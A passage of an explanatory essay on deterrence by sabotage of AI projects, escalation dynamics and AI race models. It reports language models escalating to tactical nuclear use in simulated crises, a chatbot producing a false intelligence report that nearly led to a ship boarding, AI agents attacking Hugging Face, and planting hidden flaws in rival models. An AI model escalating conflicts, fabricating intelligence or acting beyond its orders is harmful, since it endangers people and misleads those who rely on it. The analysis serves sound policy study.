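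MAIM's proponents also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. This conflicts with governments' efforts to protect model weights from theft. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should therefore not pursue the highest level of computer security.

### A description or a recommendation

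Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claimed that states were already approaching this condition and should make it more stable. Delaney separated the two claims, because sabotage could be likely without being desirable, or vice versa.

Little in the public record of 2026 supports the description so far. Claude Mythos Preview alarmed Chinese officials, but the countermeasures they reportedly drafted were sanctions and trade restrictions. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI discussing AI that speeds up AI research. If fear of sabotage already restrained these companies, they would have reason to say less about such AI.

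This evidence does not refute the description. Nobody claims that Mythos is a superintelligence, and a government preparing to sabotage a data centre would hide its preparations. Hendrycks and Khoja think that spying on rival AI projects and preparing to attack them are routine work for intelligence agencies and military hackers, who would have little need for a new doctrine before they started.

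### Whether rivals can see a bid for dominance

A state can't estimate p well if it does not know what its rival is building. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) calls this MAIM's critical vulnerability and gives four reasons for it.

Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to count, but they may be poor measures of progress. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with its R1 model, developed with much less infrastructure than leading American models needed. Its developers partly credited better algorithms, which can't be seen in satellite images.

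Progress could also come in a burst that ends before a rival understands it. The work is spread over many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States, some with several sites. Arnold thinks Chinese spies have an easier task than American ones, because American laboratories are poorly protected and Chinese firms work under a state with few limits on counterintelligence.

Finally, spying can itself start a confrontation, because the victim cannot tell monitoring from theft. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it.

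Weak evidence and a low threshold could together lead a government to sabotage mostly harmless projects. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that 80% of those bids and 30% of ordinary projects involve a sudden purchase of chips. By Bayes' rule, a government that sees such a purchase should raise p from 0.10 to 80 ÷ 350, or 0.23. This is above the threshold of 0.16, so it sabotages the project. In 270 of those 350 cases, the target will be harmless, such as the national cloud-computing service in Arnold's example. The government will also miss 20 of the 100 real bids because it saw no sudden purchase of chips.

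Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would fear one another's projects even without a theory of sabotage, and that their proposed verification would improve visibility. They also say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to react.

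If better inspection reduced the share of ordinary projects that looked suspicious from 30% to 5%, an alarming sign would raise p to 0.64, and only 45 of 125 attacks would be mistaken. But such inspection needs cooperation that does not yet exist, and the threat of sabotage gives every developer a reason to hide its progress. Arnold expects states to spread false information that makes them look further behind than they are. MAIM could therefore worsen the problem that its supporters attribute to the race, at least until inspections begin.

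Poor observation can also make p too low. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If those people are wrong, China's leaders might not see the danger even if Chinese intelligence accurately reported every American training run.

### Whether red lines need to be clear

Even a government with good information needs to decide what its rival must not do. In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, treats a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat of punishment as parts of deterrence. The paper finds that MAIM in its present form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Lonergan raises a similar concern, doubting that states could define a reliable sign that AI has reached a decisive level.

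This objection concerns the threatened state's need to guess p, the other side's estimate. The threat works only if the threatened state can predict which of its actions would push p past the threshold. Progress toward superintelligence has no event as clear as a missile launch. Delaney describes how the United States could gradually add computing power and enlarge its training runs, so that no single step gave China an obvious point at which to act.

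Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they have named a red line, a recursion in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without people. They also deny that a deterrent threat must be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could provoke a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to bring down the American power grid. Many laws are also imprecise, requiring people to behave "reasonably," but still influence what they do.

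The power grid is weaker evidence than it seems, because rivals may never have wanted to bring it down in peacetime. Legal standards work partly because a judge can decide afterwards what was reasonable and the losing side usually accepts the ruling, but no court could settle a dispute between two governments over whether a training run had justified sabotage.

Delaney gives a better example in support of Hendrycks and Khoja. NATO has not said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a member state will shoot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no member state would respond. A vague threat can therefore discourage the boldest behaviour, even if it leaves marginal cases unclear.

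Expanding in small steps also matters less if a state follows the inequality. If each American expansion raised China's estimate of p by 0.02 from a starting point of 0.10, the fourth would take it past the threshold of 0.16, even though it was no larger than the others. Incremental growth protects the leading state only if its rival reacts to sudden changes and ignores the total. The danger is that neither government would know beforehand which expansion would take the estimate past the threshold.

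### How much delay sabotage buys

The owner of a data centre keeps what it has learned even after a successful attack. It can rebuild, move the work underground or spread training over many sites, all of which lower d. If d falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.16 to 0.8, and a state would have to be at least 80% sure of the danger before it acted.

A low d also weakens the threat for the state it is meant to deter. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on the original proposal, argues that a state loses about as much by stopping its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. In the attacker's calculation from the previous section, a project that costs 100 to attempt and is worth 1,000 if it succeeds remains attractive as long as its chance of success is above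 0.1. Sabotage with no further punishment would therefore have to stop more than nine in ten such projects to deter a state from attempting one.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years, and that protecting a project against every form of sabotage would take money and time away from research. They also argue that sabotage can be useful even when it does not stop a determined rival. Sabotaging the most dangerous methods, especially a recursion, could make safer methods more attractive. A rival that fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate would show that it was belligerent, and other states could then consider stronger measures.

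Much of this reply is sound, but the effect it describes is weaker than the word "deterrence" suggests, because a threat that slows a rival or changes its methods has not persuaded it to give up. The last step is also doubtful, because fortifying a data centre is weak evidence of a bid for dominance. Developers have ordinary reasons to do it, including protection against theft and drone strikes like those on Amazon's sites in the Gulf.

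A delay is most valuable to a state that can use the time gained. Delaney counts a sabotage campaign as successful if it sets American AI back by at least six months. That might be long enough for China to close a small gap, but it would only postpone the danger for Russia, unless Russia could keep repeating the attack or the delay led to an agreement. Delaney also mentions a subtler form of sabotage whose effects might last longer. A state could insert a hidden flaw into a rival's model, or merely claim to have done so, and the rival might then be afraid to trust the model with military work.

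### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

MAIM gets some of its appeal from its resemblance to MAD, which many people credit with preventing nuclear war. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney find the resemblance poor in a critique that Wildeford published as *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and its victim can reliably strike back, whereas sabotage of an AI project may fail and its victim may not know who did it.

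Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they use MAD to explain MAIM, but that the case for MAIM rests on features of AI. MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before its owner can use it. MAIM is therefore deterrence by denial, as described in the previous section, and does not require attribution. A developer that expects its training run to fail has less reason to start it, regardless of who would cause the failure.

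They are right about the logic of denial, but their escalation ladder still needs attribution, because early, limited sabotage is meant to show that a state is alarmed and will go further. An anonymous attack communicates very little. A developer whose training run kept failing might blame its own engineers, much as Iran at first misread the damage from Stuxnet. To send a message, the saboteur has to reveal enough for the victim to identify who did it, which also allows the victim to retaliate.

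Nuclear weapons also affect L. A rival that built superintelligence would have much less power over a state that could still destroy its cities. Delaney thinks an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a large arsenal. The rival might use miniature drones to block missile launchers, for example, but dozens of warheads could survive. If the arsenal reduced L from 1,000 to 200, the threshold for sabotage would rise from 0.16 to 0.8.

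A state may also expect never to fall far behind. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and that states can't base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about this. A defence ministry would probably agree, but it might decide to steal the leader's model to keep up, which would be less risky than attacking a nuclear power. Delaney notes that even with a stolen model, China might lack the chips to compete.

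### The cost of retaliation

Most of the disagreement about whether anyone would go beyond hacking is about C. Delaney gives fear of escalation as a reason for China not to act, especially if Washington had publicly promised severe retaliation. He observes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars. Data centres also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, so the victim may see an attack on AI research as an attack on its whole economy. If an American promise of retaliation raised C from 80 to 300, the threshold would rise to 0.6.

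Rehman and colleagues worry that a state might attack too early on poor intelligence, and describe the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is self-defence, because the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one. They admit that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect this to change, and note that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

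C depends less on who is right about this than on what the victim believes. A government that considers its AI project an ordinary commercial enterprise will treat an attack on it as unprovoked. If opinion changes as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, C will fall and sabotage, including mistaken sabotage, will become more likely.

In September 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considered the same options from the American side. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he wrote that cyberattacks on a Chinese project "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", while missiles and bombs would be the most dangerous option. Despite the headline, he urged the government to prepare for a scenario in which China was about to develop artificial general intelligence first.

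The Chinese state newspaper Global Times ignored that condition in its editorial response, *Military strikes on China's data centers*. The editorial compared armed attacks on civilian infrastructure to terrorism, noted that both countries have nuclear weapons, and suggested that the ideas could become official policy because CNAS has close ties to the US government. An editorial is not a binding commitment and does not reveal what Chinese commanders would do, but this one shows how easily a contingency plan can become a provocation. If Chinese officials expected such an attack whatever China did, the threat would not meet Schelling's condition of safety.

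Hendrycks and Khoja's broader answer is that escalation will be unavoidable if states act rationally and take no cooperative measures. They say that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. Limited sabotage would at least give both sides a chance to negotiate before a war. This comparison favours MAIM only if war is the likely alternative. If most states would otherwise do nothing, a doctrine that makes sabotage acceptable adds a new danger.

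### How likely a preventive attack is

Delaney judges that there is a 70% chance China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will set American AI back by at least six months through sabotage. If that also happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that all three will happen.

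These estimates are one researcher's guesses, and lowering or raising each by ten percentage points would change the result from 25% to 15% or 39%. Delaney points out that the second estimate also depends on the third, because China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to fight. The 25% is the chance that sabotage works as a restraint. The same estimates give a 17% chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down, and some of those cases could end in war.

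RAND researchers are more doubtful that states would go to war over AI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) analyses the variables that create pressure for preventive war and applies them to three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, as does the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. A low probability of war does not rule out the hacking and covert damage at the bottom of the escalation ladder.

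The sabotage threshold helps explain why the probability of an attack might be low. A government would have to believe that AGI will transform the balance of power, that a rival will get there first and use the advantage against it, that an attack would do more than briefly delay the rival, and that the retaliation would be bearable. Doubt about any one of these can be enough to prevent an attack. For example, if p is 0.3, d is 0.2, L is 1,000 and C is 300, the government would lose 300 to avoid an expected loss of 60.

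The newsletter Import AI summarises Burdette and Demelash as concluding that the race will make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Researchers who persuade governments to take AGI seriously may therefore raise p and L, and with them the risk of an attack. Import AI predicts that most people will call it crazy to keep officials uninformed, but does not treat this objection as decisive.

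Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. MAIM is mainly about preventing a rival's monopoly, but this finding also fits the inequality. A state that already has AGI has seen what it can do, so it would have fewer doubts about what a rival could do with it. It might also use AGI to make its sabotage more effective, which would raise d, and to protect itself from retaliation, which would lower C. If the monopolist's p is 0.4, d is 0.6, L is 500 and C is 60, sabotage would remove an expected loss of 120, which is twice C.

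A state without AGI can foresee this. If it expects the monopolist to attack its AI programme later, it has more to lose by waiting, which raises L and gives it another reason to act first. A promise by the monopolist to leave the programme alone would face the same commitment problem.

### Making a rival's success survivable

Several of MAIM's critics would rather change the conditions that make sabotage attractive. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Reassurance would lower p, and a later section covers how a state could provide it.

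Resilience mainly reduces L, a state's expected loss from a rival's success. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to avoid disaster however AGI develops, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. If such preparations cut a state's L from 1,000 to 400, its threshold for sabotage would rise from 0.16 to 0.4.

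This advice conflicts with MAIM on how well states should protect their AI projects. A resilient American industry would lower d for a Chinese saboteur, so China would have less to gain from a limited attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would worry that China might then turn to more violent attacks. That risk depends on L, because China would have little reason to escalate if it could survive American success, but might still consider missiles if it expected to lose everything.

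## How an exchange escalates or stops

Hendrycks and Khoja would take a heavily fortified data centre as a sign of belligerence, while Frelinger and Mueller recommend hardening the AI industry as an ordinary precaution. A government that sees a rival fortifying has to choose between these readings, and the rival must then interpret its response. The political scientist Robert Jervis described two courses such an exchange can take in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976).

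### The deterrence model and the spiral model

In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and looks for weakness. If it wins a concession, it concludes that its next demand will succeed too. The usual example is Munich in 1938. Britain and France let Germany annex part of Czechoslovakia, and German troops were in Prague within six months.

In the spiral model, a state's rival mainly wants to be safe. If the state is firm, the rival arms out of fear, and the state takes this as proof that it was right to be firm. The usual example is Europe before 1914, though historians still argue over how far fear caused the First World War and how far German ambition did.

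A government facing a rival that arms and complains could be in either situation, and the two models recommend opposite policies. Jervis observed that a state with peaceful intentions tends to assume its rivals know this, so it sees their alarm as a pretext. An American official who thinks of Project Glasswing as a repair programme could easily dismiss Chinese anxiety about it for the same reason.

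The choice of policy depends on how likely each kind of rival is and how much each mistake would cost. With invented costs:

| Policy | Cost if the rival wants to expand | Cost if the rival wants safety |
|---|---|---|
| Stand firm | 10 | 40 |
| Make concessions | 100 | 0 |

If a is the probability that the rival wants to expand, the expected loss is 10a + 40(1 − a) from standing firm and 100a from making concessions. Standing firm has the lower expected loss when a is above 40 ÷ 130, or about 0.31. A government that thinks the two kinds of rival are equally likely should therefore stand firm, but it should also look for evidence that could change its mind.

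### What would tell a government which model it is in

A hostile reply to firmness is poor evidence of whether a rival is expansionist or frightened, because both kinds would probably give one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an expansionist rival replies with hostility 80% of the time and a frightened one 70% of the time. A government that initially put the probability of facing an expansionist rival at 0.5 should raise it only to 0.53 after a hostile reply.

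A small concession is a better test. Suppose an expansionist rival exploits it 70% of the time and otherwise reciprocates, while a frightened one exploits it only 20% of the time. If the rival exploits the concession, the probability that it is expansionist rises from 0.5 to 0.78. If it reciprocates, the probability falls to 0.27, below the threshold of 0.31, and further concessions become the policy with the lower expected loss. The concession has to be small enough that the government can bear to lose it. An expansionist rival that recognises the test may also reciprocate once and wait for a larger concession.

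Timing also helps distinguish a frightened rival from an expansionist one. A frightened rival's military effort should rise and fall with the threats it faces, while an expansionist rival's should continue when those threats recede. A frightened rival should also prefer defensive measures when it has the choice, and it should stop increasing its demands once it is safe.

The Chinese response to Claude Mythos Preview fits the spiral model on the second-to-last point, since Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, used a journal article to call for better warning and faster repairs. The article reveals little about what else his ministry was doing, because a minister planning to use AI for attacks would not announce it there.

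Since the evidence is usually this limited, Jervis recommended policies whose consequences would be tolerable if the government had misjudged its rival. One example is buying weapons that help deter an attack but are less useful for starting one, though AI makes his advice harder to follow.

### How AI sharpens the security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less safe. The political scientist John Herz introduced the term in 1950. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that the dilemma is more severe when attack is easier than defence or when observers can't tell preparations for one from preparations for the other, and most severe when both are true. A fortress on a border worries the neighbours less than a tank division does, because the fortress can't move.

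An AI model that finds software flaws comes close to meeting the second of these conditions, because its owner can use the same search to fix flaws or to exploit them. A rival can't observe which use the owner intends, and the owner may change its mind later.

Whether attack is easier than defence depends mainly on how fast the target can make repairs, as it does with threats. For an electricity network with old control equipment, the security dilemma is close to the worst case in Jervis's theory.

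Some repairs distinguish defensive from offensive intent. If American engineers repair a flaw in Linux, American hackers can no longer use it against Chinese servers that install the update. Repairing software that only Americans use takes no such option away from those hackers, so it is much weaker evidence of defensive intent.

AI may also help governments respond faster. Generous and colleagues expect that a government using AI could make decisions in real time. This is an advantage in the deterrence model, because an aggressor can't count on finishing before its victim reacts, but it is dangerous in the spiral model, because a government that wrongly believes it was attacked has less time to discover the mistake.

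### How small risks of misreading add up

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals have 50 incidents a year, such as intrusions, strange outages or alarming product launches, and that each incident independently has a 2% chance of producing a dangerous misreading. The chance of a year without one is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%.

Halving either the number of incidents or the risk in each reduces the annual chance to 40%. A review that catches nine out of ten misreadings before anybody acts reduces it to 9.5%. But over ten years the chance with the review is still 63%, about the same as in one year without it.

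Real incidents are seldom independent. Suppose two governments face 50 incidents a year, and the chance of dangerously misreading each one is 0.5% in four years out of five and 8% in the fifth, when relations are bad. The average is 2%, but the chance of at least one dangerous misreading is 22% in a calm year and 98% in a tense one, when the expected number is four. Misreadings would then cluster when officials are least inclined to give the other side the benefit of the doubt. Widespread use of one AI model could have a similar effect, because many analysts might get the same wrong answer at once.

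### The misidentified Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a misreading that nearly caused a military operation. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

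Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, citing CNN, reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

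Four sources told CNN that the military had planned to intercept the ship. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), two of the four said that armed troops were preparing to board, and two sources said that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked into the report only shortly before the planned operation and then called the operation off.

The US government has neither confirmed nor denied this to the press. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Pentagon did not answer CNN and that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. In The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a Defense Department official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports and said the department was committed to verifying its intelligence rigorously.

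The story therefore rests on CNN's anonymous sources, and the many outlets that repeated it did not independently confirm it. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Their letter relied on public reports, so it doesn't confirm the story either.

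If CNN's account is right, the second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Officers trust a standard intelligence report partly because someone has had to assemble and check the evidence to write it. In Jervis's terms, they treat the format as an index of careful work. A chatbot can produce the format without the work, so the format is now weak evidence of it.

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the model misled the military while under direct human supervision, unlike the rogue AI in the stories that were getting more attention. People also caught the mistake, but very late. An analysis in The National Interest, which the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan summarised, raises the possibility that somebody could deliberately manipulate such a system. A third country that wanted trouble between Washington and Beijing might plant false shipping records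 for a chatbot to find.

It is harder to judge how close the two countries came to war. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but a boarding would have led to war only after several more decisions. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. After weeks of dispute, an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China was furious, but the dispute went no further. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because China agreed to that inspection and its military was much weaker then.

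China's public reaction in 2026 was mild. Two days after CNN's story, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese analysts who wanted the two countries to work together on AI safety. But they were discussing an operation that the Americans had cancelled months earlier, so their tone is weak evidence of how Beijing would have reacted to armed Americans boarding the ship.

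### Retaliation after one mistake

If the boarding had gone ahead, China might have answered by seizing an American ship. Game theorists study such exchanges with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, whatever one side does, the other gains by attacking, but both do better if both hold back than if both attack. A side using tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for this game, starts by holding back and then copies the other side's last move, so it retaliates after every attack and stops once the other side does.

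Tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes. In the table, states A and B are at peace until A attacks by accident in round 2.

| Round | Both play strict tit-for-tat | B is generous | A is contrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both hold back | Both hold back | Both hold back |
| 2 | A attacks by mistake | A attacks by mistake | A attacks by mistake |
| 3 | B attacks | Both hold back | B attacks |
| 4 | A attacks | Both hold back | Both hold back |
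| 5 | B attacks | Both hold back | Both hold back |

In the first case, the two sides take turns retaliating indefinitely, although neither wanted a conflict. If A also attacks by accident in round 5, both sides will then attack in every round until another mistake breaks the pattern.

Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod compared ways of handling mistaken moves in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995). They used the 63 strategies from an earlier computer tournament and added a 1% chance that any move would come out as its opposite. Generous tit-for-tat, in their version, leaves 10% of defections unpunished. Contrite tit-for-tat accepts retaliation for its own mistake without retaliating in turn. The generous strategy did very well against strategies that had not adapted to mistakes. When the others had adapted, the contrite strategy did even better, because it restored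 cooperation quickly without letting others exploit it.

If each side forgives 10% of attacks, a mistake leads to an average of nine retaliations before one side forgives. If each forgives a third, the average falls to two, but a hostile rival would then go unpunished for a third of its attacks.

Contrition avoids that drawback, but it works only if the side that made the mistake knows it did. It can work for stray AI agents. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI found the evidence in its own records and admitted responsibility. Contrition is harder in the ship case because the United States was mistaken about what China had done. Until Washington discovered the error, it would have considered the boarding justified and any Chinese reply a new provocation. Generosity can end such an exchange even if neither side knows who was wrong.

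Real governments can also choose how hard to hit back. Suppose an accident does 100 units of damage and each side then answers with 80% of what it last suffered. The replies shrink to 80, 64 and so on, and the total damage never exceeds 500. But if each side overestimates its own injuries by 25%, a reply it intends as 80% is really 100%, and the exchange never dies down. A government that wants an exchange to stop should therefore do much less damage than it thinks is proportionate.

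### Why cyber operations have seldom escalated

People seem more willing to tolerate cyberattacks than the tit-for-tat model assumes. In a survey experiment for *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider had Americans read about attacks on the United States that did comparable damage by different means. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack, even when they considered the damage equally serious.

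The experiment varied the means of attack separately from its effects, so it is good evidence that the means matter to the American public. It is weaker evidence about presidents, who have secret intelligence and advisers, and it does not cover the Chinese public. The respondents were also thinking of hackers under somebody's command. They might be more forgiving if an AI agent attacked without orders, or more frightened if nobody could call it off. Missile strikes on AI projects would lose whatever tolerance people have for hacking, so the result gives little reassurance that such strikes would not escalate.

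In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan find that cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to escalation. A state can seldom answer an attack at once with an equally damaging one, because getting access to the right target can take months. The damage from cyber operations is usually limited and often reversible. Secrecy also lets a victim ignore an attack without looking weak.

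A cyberattack can replace a more violent response. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and the United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military systems instead.

This record is stronger evidence than a survey because it covers decisions that had real consequences. But AI could weaken the first of the Lonergans' explanations, since a state whose model keeps finding new flaws might be able to reply within days. Secrecy would also help less if agents left obvious traces across thousands of machines.

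A record of incidents without war also rules out less than it seems to. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 comparable incidents had passed without one leading to war. The true risk could still be as high as 1.5% per incident, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no war in 200. With 50 incidents a year, that risk would give a 53% annual chance of war. Nobody thinks the real figure is anywhere near that high, but the reasons for thinking so have to come from explanations like the Lonergans', not from counting incidents.

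### What people do when the attacker may be a machine

Governments have almost never had to decide whether an AI attacked them without human direction. RAND has explored the problem through exercises, including one based on a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Participants played senior American officials facing destructive cyberattacks on the United States, without knowing whether the attacker was a foreign state, another group or AI agents acting alone.

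The players' choices depended heavily on who or what they thought was responsible. Those who suspected a state considered ways to pressure or punish it, while an AI outside anyone's control would need to be contained, perhaps with help from the same foreign states. A government that guessed wrong could threaten the country whose help it most needed.

Such exercises help identify which questions officials would ask and which tools they would lack. They can't show how often a real crisis would escalate, because only a few groups played a prewritten scenario, and no player had to live with the result. American players also can't show how Chinese leaders would act on the same evidence.

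### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Leaders may increasingly consult AI models about such decisions. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, two Democratic members of Congress wrote to President Trump, citing public reports that he had asked the chatbot Grok in December 2025 how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president. The letter also mentioned the misidentified ship and asked for a White House briefing by 11 November.

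For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing nuclear states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model could announce one action and take another, choosing from a ladder of options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No AI model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and when both sides found each other's threats credible, the conflict sped up. This pattern is closer to the spiral model than to the deterrence model, even though the AIs could reason at length about deterrence.

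In 86% of the games, at least one action turned out more severe than the model had intended. Strict retaliation does the most harm under these conditions, and the models showed little of the generosity that would have repaired it. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when there was a deadline. A compellent threat with a deadline might put similar pressure on a government that relied on such a model for advice.

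The results do not mean that governments advised by AI would use nuclear weapons in 95% of crises. Twenty-one games are a small sample, the design pushed both sides into confrontation, and no lives were at stake. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may behave differently. The games also had no human players for comparison, so they can't show whether people would have done better in the same scenario.

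*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared 214 national-security experts with older language models that simulated the same teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. An official who checked a model's advice on a few ordinary questions might therefore come to trust it and discover the difference only when deciding whether to fire.

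## How signals feed a race for capability

A government or developer that sees a rival's new AI model can retaliate, give way, or try to build a stronger model first, and it may save time by testing less if it tries to build one. Researchers have modelled this choice mathematically, and their results differ on whether competitors are safer when they know each other's strength. The numbers in this section's examples are invented unless the text cites a source.

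### How a close race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

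The winning team gets 1 if it succeeds, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds losing. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and the follower accepts defeat, the follower can expect s(1 − e). To overtake, the follower has to make up the gap by taking more risk, so its own safety must be just below s − Δ. That is also roughly what it can expect if it wins. It will therefore overtake if:

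s − Δ > s(1 − e)

This simplifies to s > Δ ÷ e. The leader can raise safety only to Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1, because any higher level would make it worthwhile for the follower to overtake.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower expects a payoff of 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower would expect 0.3 from losing and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake. If enmity were only 0.25, the leader could raise its safety to 0.8 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%.

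Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's. A leader that would not mind losing therefore still has to cut corners if its rival would mind very much.

### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know less. The table shows the results of their formulas for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.5.

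| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 23% |
| Both capabilities | 52% | 16% |

A team that knows nothing about its position has little reason to cut corners on safety. A small cut changes the result only if the two teams are almost level, but it adds to the danger every time the team wins. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble. If two teams know they are level, each knows that a small cut will decide the race, so they keep undercutting each other on safety.

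Knowing a rival's strength does not always make a race more dangerous. When enmity is low, a race between teams that know each other's strength is dangerous only if it is very close, and most pairs of teams are not that close. Teams that know only their own strength will take risks if they are weak, even against a weaker rival.

More competitors usually add to the danger. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster when nobody knows anything rises from 25% to 70%.

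In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were effectively in the first row of the table, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers that publish test scores every few weeks are now much closer to the last row, though the scores are noisy. They can't return to the first row, so the practical choice is between the second and third.

### When a small lead does not settle the race

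Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption, because research involves luck. In their model of two competing states, a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability:

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))

Here exp is the exponential function, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how reliably a better score leads to victory. If d is 0.2, the state in front wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 98% of the time when m is 20. As m grows without limit, luck stops affecting the outcome and the leader's safety is again Δ ÷ e.

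When decisiveness is low, cutting corners hardly improves a state's chance of winning, so the state has little reason to do it. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous.

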